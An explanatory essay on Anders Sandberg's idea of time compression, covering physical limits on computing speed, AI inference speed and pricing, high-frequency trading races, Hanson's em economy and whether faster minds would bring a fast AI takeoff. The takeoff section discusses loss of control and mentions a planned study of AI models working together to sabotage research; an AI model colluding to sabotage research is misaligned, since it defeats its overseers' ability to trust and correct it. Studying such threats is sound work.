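# Sandberg's "There is plenty of time at the bottom": time compression and minds that run faster than humans

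## What is time compression, and how much faster can computers and minds run?

Time compression means that computing and other automated processes take less time to do a task. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019), an article in the journal *Foresight*, briefly reviews science and trends to explain why computation will probably keep getting faster, then analyses what follows for economics, risk, ethics and governance. Sandberg was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His title adapts "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman on how much smaller machines could become.

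Sandberg had discussed the subject earlier in a podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Anders Sandberg on the Ethics of Time Compression in Computing* (2016). The show notes cover the physics of computers, productivity, automated trading and sudden leaps in AI, and end with the question of whether humans can speed up. This account of Sandberg's views is based on the article's abstract and those notes.

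The abstract covers computing and automated processes in general, including payment systems and trading programs as well as anything that thinks. According to Sandberg, speed is valuable because it raises productivity, makes results timely or early, and changes how feedback between systems works. The drawbacks he lists include loss of control, risks that spread through whole systems, and wider inequality between fast and slow agents. Minds that run faster than human ones are an extreme case of time compression. The standard thought experiment is a brain emulation, or "em", a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain that thinks and behaves like the original and could run faster on a faster computer.

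### Faster than what

A speedup is how many times faster one process runs than another. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a computer that simulates an entire world, including its inhabitants. If the computer's speed doubles, the inhabitants think twice as fast, but their surroundings also change twice as fast, so they notice no difference within the simulation. If they could see the outside world, it would seem to slow down. Hutter concludes that the speedup has no net effect without an outside clock for comparison.

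If only the environment speeds up, an agent receives more information for each action it takes and has less time to think about it. Hutter gives the example of a worker who would get more done if slow colleagues worked faster. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, but new observations seem to it to arrive slowly. Its decisions per hour of outside time should improve, though Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can extract from a small amount of information. Sandberg similarly warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, since they may rest on little data.

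Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. If two programs give the same answers to the same questions, it is doubtful that the faster one is more intelligent, and humans' advantage over dogs is something other than speed. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because many search and planning programs find better answers the longer they run. Running such a program a thousand times faster can produce the same answer sooner or a better answer in the same time.

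### The ceiling on processing

Sandberg judges that current computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed. Better algorithms may add as much speed as reaching those limits would, but their gains are hard to predict or bound. He thinks communication and sensing already run at their physical speed limits, although bandwidth, the amount of data a channel carries per second, will probably grow a good deal.

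The ceiling on processing comes from quantum mechanics. A computing machine has to pass from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the average energy of a system, measured from its lowest possible level, limits how quickly it can do this. *Spacetime foam* (2008) has a short version of the proof. Describe the system as a combination of energy levels Eₙ with weights |cₙ|², the lowest level being zero. Let S(t) be the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state. Its real part is

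Re S = Σ |cₙ|² cos(Eₙt/ħ),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For every x ≥ 0 it is true that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting Eₙt/ħ in place of x and adding up over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S,

where E is the average energy. The two states are perfectly distinguishable only when S is zero, which means that its real and imaginary parts both vanish. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), or t ≥ πħ/(2E). One elementary step takes at least that long, so a machine with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second.

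Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this bound to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter occupying one litre. Its energy, from E = mc², is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of those counts as ten thousand elementary logical steps, the laptop would be more than 10³¹ times faster.

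Lloyd gives two reasons for the gap. Nearly all the energy in a real computer is in the mass of its particles, where it performs no logic, and a conventional machine uses billions of electrons to register a single bit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes the inefficiency to the millions of electrons that each logic gate has to move. Lloyd notes that some experimental quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the bound allows.

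The figure of 10⁵⁰ operations per second is close to useless as a guide to engineering. Nobody knows how to turn a kilogram of matter into working energy and keep control of it, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never attain these limits. But Sandberg's finding does not depend on that figure, because even one joule of usable energy permits about 6 × 10³³ operations per second, far more than any chip can perform.

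Heat sets a nearer limit than the quantum bound. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 draws 700 watts, enough to erase about 240 million bits per arithmetic operation, which is far more than any such operation needs. So conventional chips could become much more efficient before they reached this limit, but by a far smaller factor than the quantum bound allows. To go further, designers would need reversible logic, which discards no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way.

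All these figures are totals, which can be misleading about how fast a mind could run. Lloyd points out that dividing a computer's energy among N gates makes each gate N times slower but leaves the total number of operations unchanged. When each thought depends on the one before it, a mind's speed depends on serial speed, which is how fast the computer can do steps that must follow one another. Serial work favours a few fast gates packed closely together.

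Memory, by contrast, favors larger machines. The Bekenstein bound, which also appears in the interview notes, sets a finite limit on the information a region of space can hold. This limit grows with the region's size and the energy inside it. Lloyd reaches a similar limit through entropy, which measures how many distinct states a system can be in and therefore how many bits it can register. At the Bekenstein limit, adding memory without adding energy requires a bigger machine, which signals take longer to cross.

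### Light delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. To a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human one, every delay in the outside world feels 1,000 times as long. Suppose that contact feels immediate if the answer comes back within a tenth of a second of subjective time, which is time as measured by the mind's own thinking. For the thousandfold mind, that is a ten-thousandth of a second on the outside clock. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so a partner can be at most 15 kilometres away for the signal to make the round trip. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres.

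| Speedup | Outside time in which one subjective year passes | Reach of a round trip within 0.1 subjective seconds | Subjective wait for a round trip to the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 15 km | 2.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 15 m | 37 hours |

These are best cases, since light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum and network equipment adds delays. An ordinary person can talk with almost anyone on Earth and hardly notice the lag. A thousandfold em could do so only within a city, and a millionfold em only within a building. For the millionfold em, sending a message to another continent would be more like sending a letter. Extra bandwidth would allow longer messages but wouldn't make them arrive sooner.

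### What a faster mind would cost to run

In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running an em should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because the brain's neurons all work at once and simulating them can be divided among many processors. One processor might simulate a million neurons in turn, or a thousand processors might simulate a thousand neurons each. The thousand processors finish each moment of thought a thousand times sooner and cost a thousand times as much per hour of outside time, so an hour of subjective time costs the same either way.

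Hanson calls the point where this proportion breaks down the "top cheap" speed, and he estimates it in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, so an em limited by signal delay could run between one million and 300 million times faster than a brain. The second is based on computing speed. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits Hanson cites switch about ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain.

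Both estimates rest on assumptions. The figure of 10,000 cycles is assumed because nobody has written the program, and Hanson adds that the top cheap speed would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive. His signal estimate also assumes hardware the size of a human brain. Hardware a hundred times as wide would lower the ceiling a hundredfold, to between ten thousand and three million. The claim that cost rises in proportion to speed is more secure, because it depends only on the brain's parallelism, not on a particular top speed.

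### How fast AI runs now

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil argued that a tick of a chip's clock does not correspond to any useful piece of thinking. He was responding to a cruder version of Hanson's comparison that is common in discussions of AI. It holds that AI must think millions of times faster than people, because synapses fire up to about 100 times a second and a modern chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching data from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, each of which takes at least 100 microseconds if it makes good use of the chip. A large model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million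 ticks, to produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. That is about 50 tokens per second, not far above the speed at which people read.

The same chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this increases only parallel output, not serial speed. Erdil also cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what an H100 does. He concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. That goes too far, at least for writing. A commenter on the essay estimated that a quick typist writes one word per second and a model about 20, which is a real speedup but far less than a million-fold.

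An engineer who works on AI chips objected in the same discussion that the slowness comes from sharing hardware. He argued that if every connection in the network had its own multiplying circuit, a model could run one to two million times faster than a brain with 2024 chip-making technology. By his estimate, a model with 175 billion connections would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The objection to this was light delay, because a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a much larger network, would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that builders would use thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock. That solves the clock problem, but signals must still travel between the chips before the next token can appear. He also conceded that slower shared hardware earns more from the same silicon,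 and that at such speeds a robot's limbs and cameras could not keep up with its processor.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turned the argument into a quantitative model. In its simplest form, the time per token is the time the chips spend exchanging partial results, about four times per layer, plus the time needed to read the language model's parameters from memory or to do the arithmetic, whichever takes longer. Adding chips shortens the reading and the arithmetic but lengthens each exchange, roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain number, more chips make the language model slower. With H100s, this simple version gives a maximum of 148 tokens per second for GPT-3, on 42 chips, and 56 for GPT-4, on 173 chips. The GPT-4 figure relies on outside reports of its design.

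Erdil finds that the minimum time per token grows with about the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger is about ten times slower. This closely fits Google's measurements of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token on PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil also compares three Nvidia chips released between 2017 and 2022. Each new generation raised the speed available at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%. At that rate, a thousandfold speedup would take 31 generations.

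Software can improve faster than that. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, using a rule that preserves the exact statistics of the large model's output. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, on the same chips at about the same cost. Hardware trends would not have predicted this gain, which is a small example of why Sandberg called algorithmic gains powerful and hard to predict.

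AI companies now sell serial speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar speedup, also up to 2.5 times. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed fast mode at double the standard price: $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, and $40 instead of $20 on Claude Opus 5.5. An older price list, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, has fast mode for an earlier model at $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate.

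These prices allow a rough check on Hanson's argument. If cost were proportional to speed, a token would cost the same however quickly it came. Anthropic's customers pay twice as much per token for tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast, which is five times as much per second of running. If the prices reflect costs, today's language models are already past their top cheap speed at the standard setting. The check is rough because prices also reflect what customers are willing to pay, and because Hanson's argument assumes a brain whose work can be divided freely, while a language model produces tokens one after another on chips that must keep stopping to exchange results.

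Other hardware has raised the limit further. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), from August, announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times faster than standard. That is 15 times Erdil's figure for 2024 and several times the maximum he calculated for large models on H100s, so his maximum applied only to one family of chips and the links between them. Larger models still run more slowly because they need more computation and more movement of data, as Er (2026) acknowledges on Cerebras's behalf in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*. OpenAI has since extended the service to its GPT-6.2 models. According to its *Flagship models* price list, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate for these models until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

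Anthropic notes that its fast mode speeds up output but leaves the wait before the first token about the same. A long report written in one go may arrive nearly 2.5 times sooner, while a job made up of hundreds of short exchanges speeds up much less because the repeated wait is a bottleneck.

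## What is faster computation worth, and who gains from it?

Sandberg attributes the value of speedups to productivity gains, timeliness, getting results early and "cybernetic feedback shifts", meaning changes in what a control system can regulate. His abstract gives no examples, so the examples here are not his.

The simplest benefit of faster computation is higher productivity. An animation studio whose computers draw frames twice as fast finishes twice as many frames a day. The gain grows smoothly with speed, and the studio could get the same gain by buying a second set of computers.

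Timeliness means having a result before it is needed. Suppose a computer takes 30 hours to forecast the weather 24 hours ahead, so the forecast arrives six hours late. A speedup of s would give 24 − 30/s hours' notice, which is positive only when s exceeds 1.25. A tenfold speedup gives 21 hours' notice, and another tenfold speedup adds less than three hours. Most of the value therefore comes soon after the computer becomes fast enough to meet its deadline.

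Early results can also be valuable without a deadline. If a drug company's simulations find a working drug a year sooner, patients get an extra year of treatment. But each doubling of speed saves less time than the last. The first takes a year off a two-year calculation, and the second takes off another six months.

Feedback control also works only if the controller reacts fast enough. Most people can balance a broom upright on one hand but not a pencil. The lean of a toppling stick of length L grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(2L/3g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time, a broom's lean doubles while a pencil's grows sixfold. A controller that reacts in a hundredth of a second can balance the pencil, which a hundred slow controllers working in parallel cannot do.

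The prices of AI services suggest that some customers will pay for speed as well as output. Anthropic's fast mode cost six times the normal price at its launch in February 2026, before a temporary discount (Willison 2026). Customers who only wanted more output could have run several standard sessions at once for far less, so those who paid for fast mode presumably wanted a particular answer sooner.

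### Being first

When several parties compete for one prize, a result is worth most to whoever gets it first. A laboratory that finds a patentable drug a day after its rival may earn nothing from it, however quickly it worked. The notes to Sandberg's interview with Philosophical Disquisitions mention winner-takes-all markets and list being last as well as being first. Being last can help in an online auction with a fixed closing time, because the last bidder leaves rivals no time to answer, and a faster bidder can wait longer before bidding.

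A simple prisoner's dilemma shows how such contests can waste money. Two equally fast firms compete for a prize worth 10, and either can pay 3 for a speedup that guarantees victory over a rival without one. If neither buys, each can expect 5. If only one buys, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If both buy, the odds are even again and each can expect 5 − 3 = 2. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both buy and end up worse off than if neither had.

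The race is wasteful only if the prize stays the same size. If it brings patients a needed drug sooner, they gain even when the laboratories do not.

### The trading race

Financial markets provide the best measurements of a speed race. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, and Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this design causes the race. They studied the prices of a futures contract and a fund that track the same index of American shares, from 2005 to 2011. Over a minute or an hour the two prices moved almost perfectly together, but over a millisecond their movements were uncorrelated. Whenever one price moved first, a fast computer could trade the other security at its old price.

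*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015), a summary of this work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Its profitability stayed the same, so traders had to be about fourteen times faster to make the same profit. In 2010, a new $300 million cable cut the trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and within a few years traders were turning to faster microwave towers.

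Budish and his co-authors use a simple model to explain who pays for this race. In the model, N equally fast firms see the same news at the same instant. One of them has posted a price that is now outdated and tries to cancel it, while the others try to trade against it. The exchange processes one message at a time, so the firm that posted the price cancels it in time only once in N races. With ten firms, it loses nine times out of ten. To cover these losses, it widens the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Investors therefore bear the cost of the race, even if competition leaves the trading firms with no profit after paying for their equipment.

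As a remedy, they propose holding an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, in which all the collected orders trade at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news broke just before the cut-off, about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, firms chasing the same outdated offer would have to outbid each other.

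That study covered a single pair of securities. To measure the whole speed race, researchers needed records of failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

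Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner was 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. In about 4% of races the message that arrived first lost, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, though the average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

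Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ordinary savers could ignore that amount, but it is large relative to the effective spread of about three basis points, and ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate the total prize at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks in London, and their alternative definitions of a race give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

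*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It found that revenue depended on being faster than the other firms, not on absolute speed. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, the firms that moved up the speed ranking did better. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than the others, so they were apparently no better at judging trades but reached more of them first. Revenue stayed just as concentrated even as new firms joined and everyone got faster.

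Those who sell speed also profit from it. Trading firms pay exchanges high fees to keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's. According to research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), this kind of income explains why exchanges have not adopted batch auctions.

Another option is to auction the head start. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, studied the effects of such an auction on Arbitrum, a blockchain network. Duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose relative to similar networks. The auction reduced the waste, but the head start still went to the highest bidder.

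### What investors get from faster trading

Defenders of fast trading reply that it makes trading cheaper and prices more accurate, and there is good evidence for both. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began replacing price quotes that traders updated by hand with automatic ones, a few stocks at a time. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this staggered change to test whether algorithmic trading caused spreads to narrow, and found that it did, especially for large companies. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that high-frequency traders push prices towards their lasting values and against temporary errors, even on the most volatile days.

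These findings are compatible with the race being wasteful. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has cut costs overall, but say that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, while computers were replacing people. That change made trading faster in absolute terms. It is hard to see what an investor gains when the winner of a race is ahead by five microseconds instead of fifty.

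*Equilibrium fast trading*, by Biais, Foucault and Moinas, models two effects of fast connections. They help investors find good prices across many exchanges, but they also let fast traders act on information before slow traders can. Firms spend too much on speed because they ignore the harm they do to slower traders. Even so, in the model, banning fast trading completely is worse than offering two kinds of market, one of which keeps fast traders out.

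### Fast managers

Speed could affect how ems organise work. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares one fast em who does two related tasks with two slower ems who do one each and talk periodically. If running costs are proportional to speed, the two arrangements cost about the same. The single em doesn't have to consult anyone, but it loses time switching between tasks and is probably less suited to each. Hanson expects the single em to be the better choice where coordination matters enough. He suggests that one very fast em could fill the top thousand or more management posts in a big organisation.

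Suppose a firm has 1,000 team leaders, and each manager above them supervises ten people. The firm needs 100 managers to supervise the team leaders, ten to supervise those managers, and one at the top, or 111 in all. A single em running 111 times as fast as a human has as much thinking time as all of them together. It could meet with every team leader for what it experiences as half an hour, and finish all 1,000 meetings in about four and a half hours of outside time. Hanson imagines subordinates running at the boss's speed during such meetings, so each team leader would be away for only about 16 seconds.

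The fast boss would also save memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that a faster em needs about as much memory as a slow one, since there is still only one mind to store. Memory already makes up most of the cost of a very slow em, so slowing it down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate, based on Grace's memory and computing figures, was that the slowest ems would run at a ten-billionth of human speed.

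This argument seems too broad, because if one fast manager is cheaper than 111 slow ones, a few fast workers should also be cheaper than many slow ones, and the firm would have no reason to run anyone slowly. Hanson's post contains a partial answer to this objection. Work that needs different skills needs different ems, and an em that operates machinery gains little by thinking much faster than the machinery moves.

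Light delay is another reason not to run too fast. Fast ems who need to talk often would have to be close together, so they would cluster in dense cities. Hanson expects ems to settle on a few standard speeds so that they can talk easily, and those who deal with humans to stay near human speed. As firms and cities spread out, the top speeds of their ems would tend to fall.

### Speed as rank

Hanson also expects faster ems to be richer and have higher status. They would outthink slower ems in negotiations and hold the key design and management jobs, and a very fast boss could own much of the firm. Slower ems would be easier to read. A boss might hide its feelings while expecting subordinates to give it direct access to theirs. Hanson concludes that this world would be even more unequal than he had imagined when he considered only differences in wealth and lifespan.

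Speed alone would not make an em rich. If all ems earn the same wage per subjective hour, one that runs ten times as fast earns ten times as much per outside hour and pays ten times as much for hardware. If the wage only just covers the hardware, nothing is left over at any speed. A fast em gets ahead when being faster than others raises the price of its time, as it can in trading. For example, it might hold a post that only one em can fill, or reach a deal before slower ems.

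The scenario also assumes that emulation works, that property and wages survive, and that ems still have jobs much like people's, with bosses, meetings and time off. One objection, raised on the economics site Econlib in a short 2016 assessment of Hanson's book, is that his whole analysis tacitly treats ems as just as human as we are.

Ems might have little need for human-style jobs. A firm could run a copy of a trained worker for ten minutes, collect the result and end the copy, much as a program calls a subroutine, and it would need few managers to do so. This would suit short, separate tasks better than a research project, where each experiment depends on the last and someone has to remember what failed and decide what to try next. Hanson's fast managers are most plausible in projects like that.

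In his abstract, Sandberg claims more broadly that speedups can worsen inequalities between agents. The trading evidence supports this within one industry, where a few firms win most of the races and newcomers struggle, although each outsider loses very little. Hanson's world could be far more unequal, because a fast em could spend its winnings on more speed. Biological humans, the subject of about 2% of Hanson's book by Econlib's estimate, could not speed up their own brains and would be among the slowest people in that economy.

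## Would much faster minds bring a fast AI takeoff?

A fast takeoff is a rapid rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, leaving little time to respond. Sandberg's abstract does not mention the idea, but the notes to his interview with Philosophical Disquisitions list "hard take-off scenarios" alongside loss of control. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of "weeks or less".

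According to the argument from speed, faster minds finish research sooner, including research on how to build better or faster minds. Those minds then finish the next round sooner still, so each cycle is shorter than the last.

Suppose researchers need two years of subjective time to double the speed of their own minds, however fast they already run. The first doubling takes two years of outside time, the second one year, and the third six months. These times add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that period. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but only after an enormous increase.

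This result depends on each doubling needing about as much thought as the last. If each needed three times as much, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress would slow. The turning point is twice as much thought, which exactly cancels the extra speed.

It also assumes that only thinking takes time. If every cycle also needs six months of outside time, perhaps for making chips or training a model, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. After that, speed doubles roughly every six months, no matter how fast the minds are. That would still be extraordinary growth, but not a takeoff within days.

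### Steps that stay slow

Experiments, factories and people do not speed up just because researchers think faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. Call the original length of a project 1, and let p be the share of the work that becomes s times faster. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the speedup of the whole project is

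S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If thinking makes up 90% of a project and becomes 50 times faster, the overall speedup S is 1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 10. Shrinking the remaining 10% would help far more. If researchers could turn nine tenths of it into thinking, the thinking share p would be 0.99, and with thinking still 50 times faster, the project would run nearly 34 times faster.

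Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have tried to imagine where they would have to wait in their own work. In March 2026 Kwa described a two-hour exercise in which a manager and two researchers played themselves over two simulated days. They pretended to have AI agents with a 50% chance of completing a well-defined task that would take a person 200 hours. The real figure at the time was about 12 hours. Most participants guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI they really had. Nobody did the work, and Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed the guesses.

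Kwa also sketched a future project to study whether AI models could work together to sabotage research. It would take about 42 days, but the agents would work for only about eight hours. Most of the time would go to experiments, checks by human contractors, a ten-day wait for access to an unreleased model, and a two-week review of the findings by an AI company. Kwa estimates that these slow steps would take about 1,000 hours, so infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by less than 1%.

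The agents would still be very useful. In the sketch, they write the test software in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But their part of the project is then so short that making them even faster would barely shorten the whole project. A researcher could finish more projects in a year by running several at once, but each would still take six weeks. That delay matters more for a takeoff than the number of projects, because each cycle depends on the results of the previous one.

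### Thinking instead of waiting

Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, but defenders of fast takeoff deny that they are. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, begins by accepting that the steps that aren't sped up limit the time saved. If two hours of a three-hour shopping trip are spent on horseback, switching to a car ten times as fast as the horse still leaves a 72-minute trip, because the hour of shopping is unchanged.

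The page then lists ways in which fast thinkers could shorten the rest. They could find the answer in data they already have, invent a quicker test, or run many rough tests side by side. They could also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is true. One of its examples is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept improving the slow steps. This is rather modest evidence of what clever people can do about bottlenecks, because the project ran only about 15% faster than planned.

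Tom Cunningham, who took part in METR's exercise, suggests that agents could predict slow results, such as reviewers' comments or benchmark scores, and carry on from there. Speculative decoding is similar: a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. If agents correctly predict the result of a two-week wait 80% of the time, and their early work is wasted otherwise, the average delay falls from 14 days to about three. Prediction helps less when the wait is there to let somebody else decide. Agents may guess what an AI company will say about a report, but they still need its reply before they publish.

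Reasoning can replace experiments more fully in some cases than in others. Einstein's general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory at the eclipse of 1919, and If Anyone Builds It argues that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. Faster thinking helps most when existing data already favour one answer and nobody has noticed.

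Luuk used a computer simulation, published in November 2026, to estimate what better guesses are worth. An agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. With probability β it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick is productive with probability r. Its chance of a productive test is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half the hypotheses are productive, the agents' chances are 0.95 and 0.55, a ratio of 1.7. If only one in a hundred is productive, the ratio is 8.3. With these values of β, the ratio can never exceed 9 (0.9/0.1).

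In the simulation, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times faster than the ordinary one when the pool contained no built-in duds, and 7.5 times faster when three quarters of the pool were duds. The superintelligent agent's time hardly changed, rising from 12 steps to 13. Its advantage grew because the harder search slowed the ordinary agent, so a large advantage is not evidence of rapid progress.

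In this model, β measures how well an agent chooses. The model leaves out thinking speed, and every test takes both agents equally long. When Luuk made each test 100 times slower, even an agent that always chose best needed about 900 units of time instead of nine. Delays for authorisation also affected the better agent more, because it wasted so little time elsewhere, and they cut its advantage in a digital setting from 8.6 to 2.8.

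The ceiling of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for β, so it isn't evidence about real minds. The model also leaves out discovery by reasoning alone, which defenders of fast takeoff emphasize. Its more useful result is that slow tests set a minimum on the time needed. Luuk accepts that this minimum is much lower where tests are digital and quick. Much of AI research relies on such tests, although large training runs can last for months and chips have to be manufactured.

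### Researchers fifty times as fast

AI research is the work that matters most for a takeoff. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) presents a thought experiment about how much automation would speed up that research. It involves three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year, but with different staff and different amounts of time to work.

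| Company | Staff | Working time | Quality of staff | Chip-years per person-year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above the median of a leading AI company | About 650,000 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a leading AI company | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speedup.

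Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks about as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods used to build and run AI) at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times faster. He argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make much slower progress needs to explain why AutomatedCorp would not make much faster progress.

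If speed were the only difference, then under Amdahl's law 92% of the work would have to be done 50 times faster for a tenfold overall gain, and 97% for a twentyfold one. But AutomatedCorp also has more and better staff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

Greenblatt considers several reasons why the two steps might not match. Each additional employee contributes less as a company grows, and he allows for this by comparing a fiftyfold increase in staff at AutomatedCorp with only a fivefold cut at SlowCorp. He concedes that people need time to get started, so SlowCorp, with only a week to work, may do worse than the ratio of working times suggests. A few brilliant researchers may also matter more than a high average level of ability, and NormalCorp already has some.

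Computing power is the more serious difficulty. For each year of work, a NormalCorp researcher has 2,500 chips and an AutomatedCorp researcher has one. Greenblatt compares the problem to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a farm with a hundred times as much gains little. He doubts that AI research is at such a point, because the computing power behind it grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after 2012 and progress continued throughout. Although this shows that adding chips remained useful, it does not show that adding researchers would remain useful without more chips.

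His other reply is harder to dismiss. He imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and have no researchers above our median, but have as much computing power. They could doubt, for the same reasons, that a human-speed company would do much better than theirs. If SlowCorp is far less productive than NormalCorp, the aliens would be wrong, and humans have no obvious reason to think that the gains from faster thinking stop at human speed.

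Greenblatt's figure is much higher than the three to five times that METR's researchers guessed, partly because AutomatedCorp has replaced its researchers entirely, while METR's staff still had to read what their agents produced and wait for people outside METR. METR's baseline also included the AI of February 2026.

Even a twentyfold speedup would not bring a takeoff within days. Greenblatt would expect it to produce at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year. The gain could then grow as the improved AIs took over the research, or shrink as good ideas became harder to find.

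### How much AI speeds up research now

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI can do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. These are success rates, not speedups, but as a rough guide, if agents did 46% of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of about 1.9.

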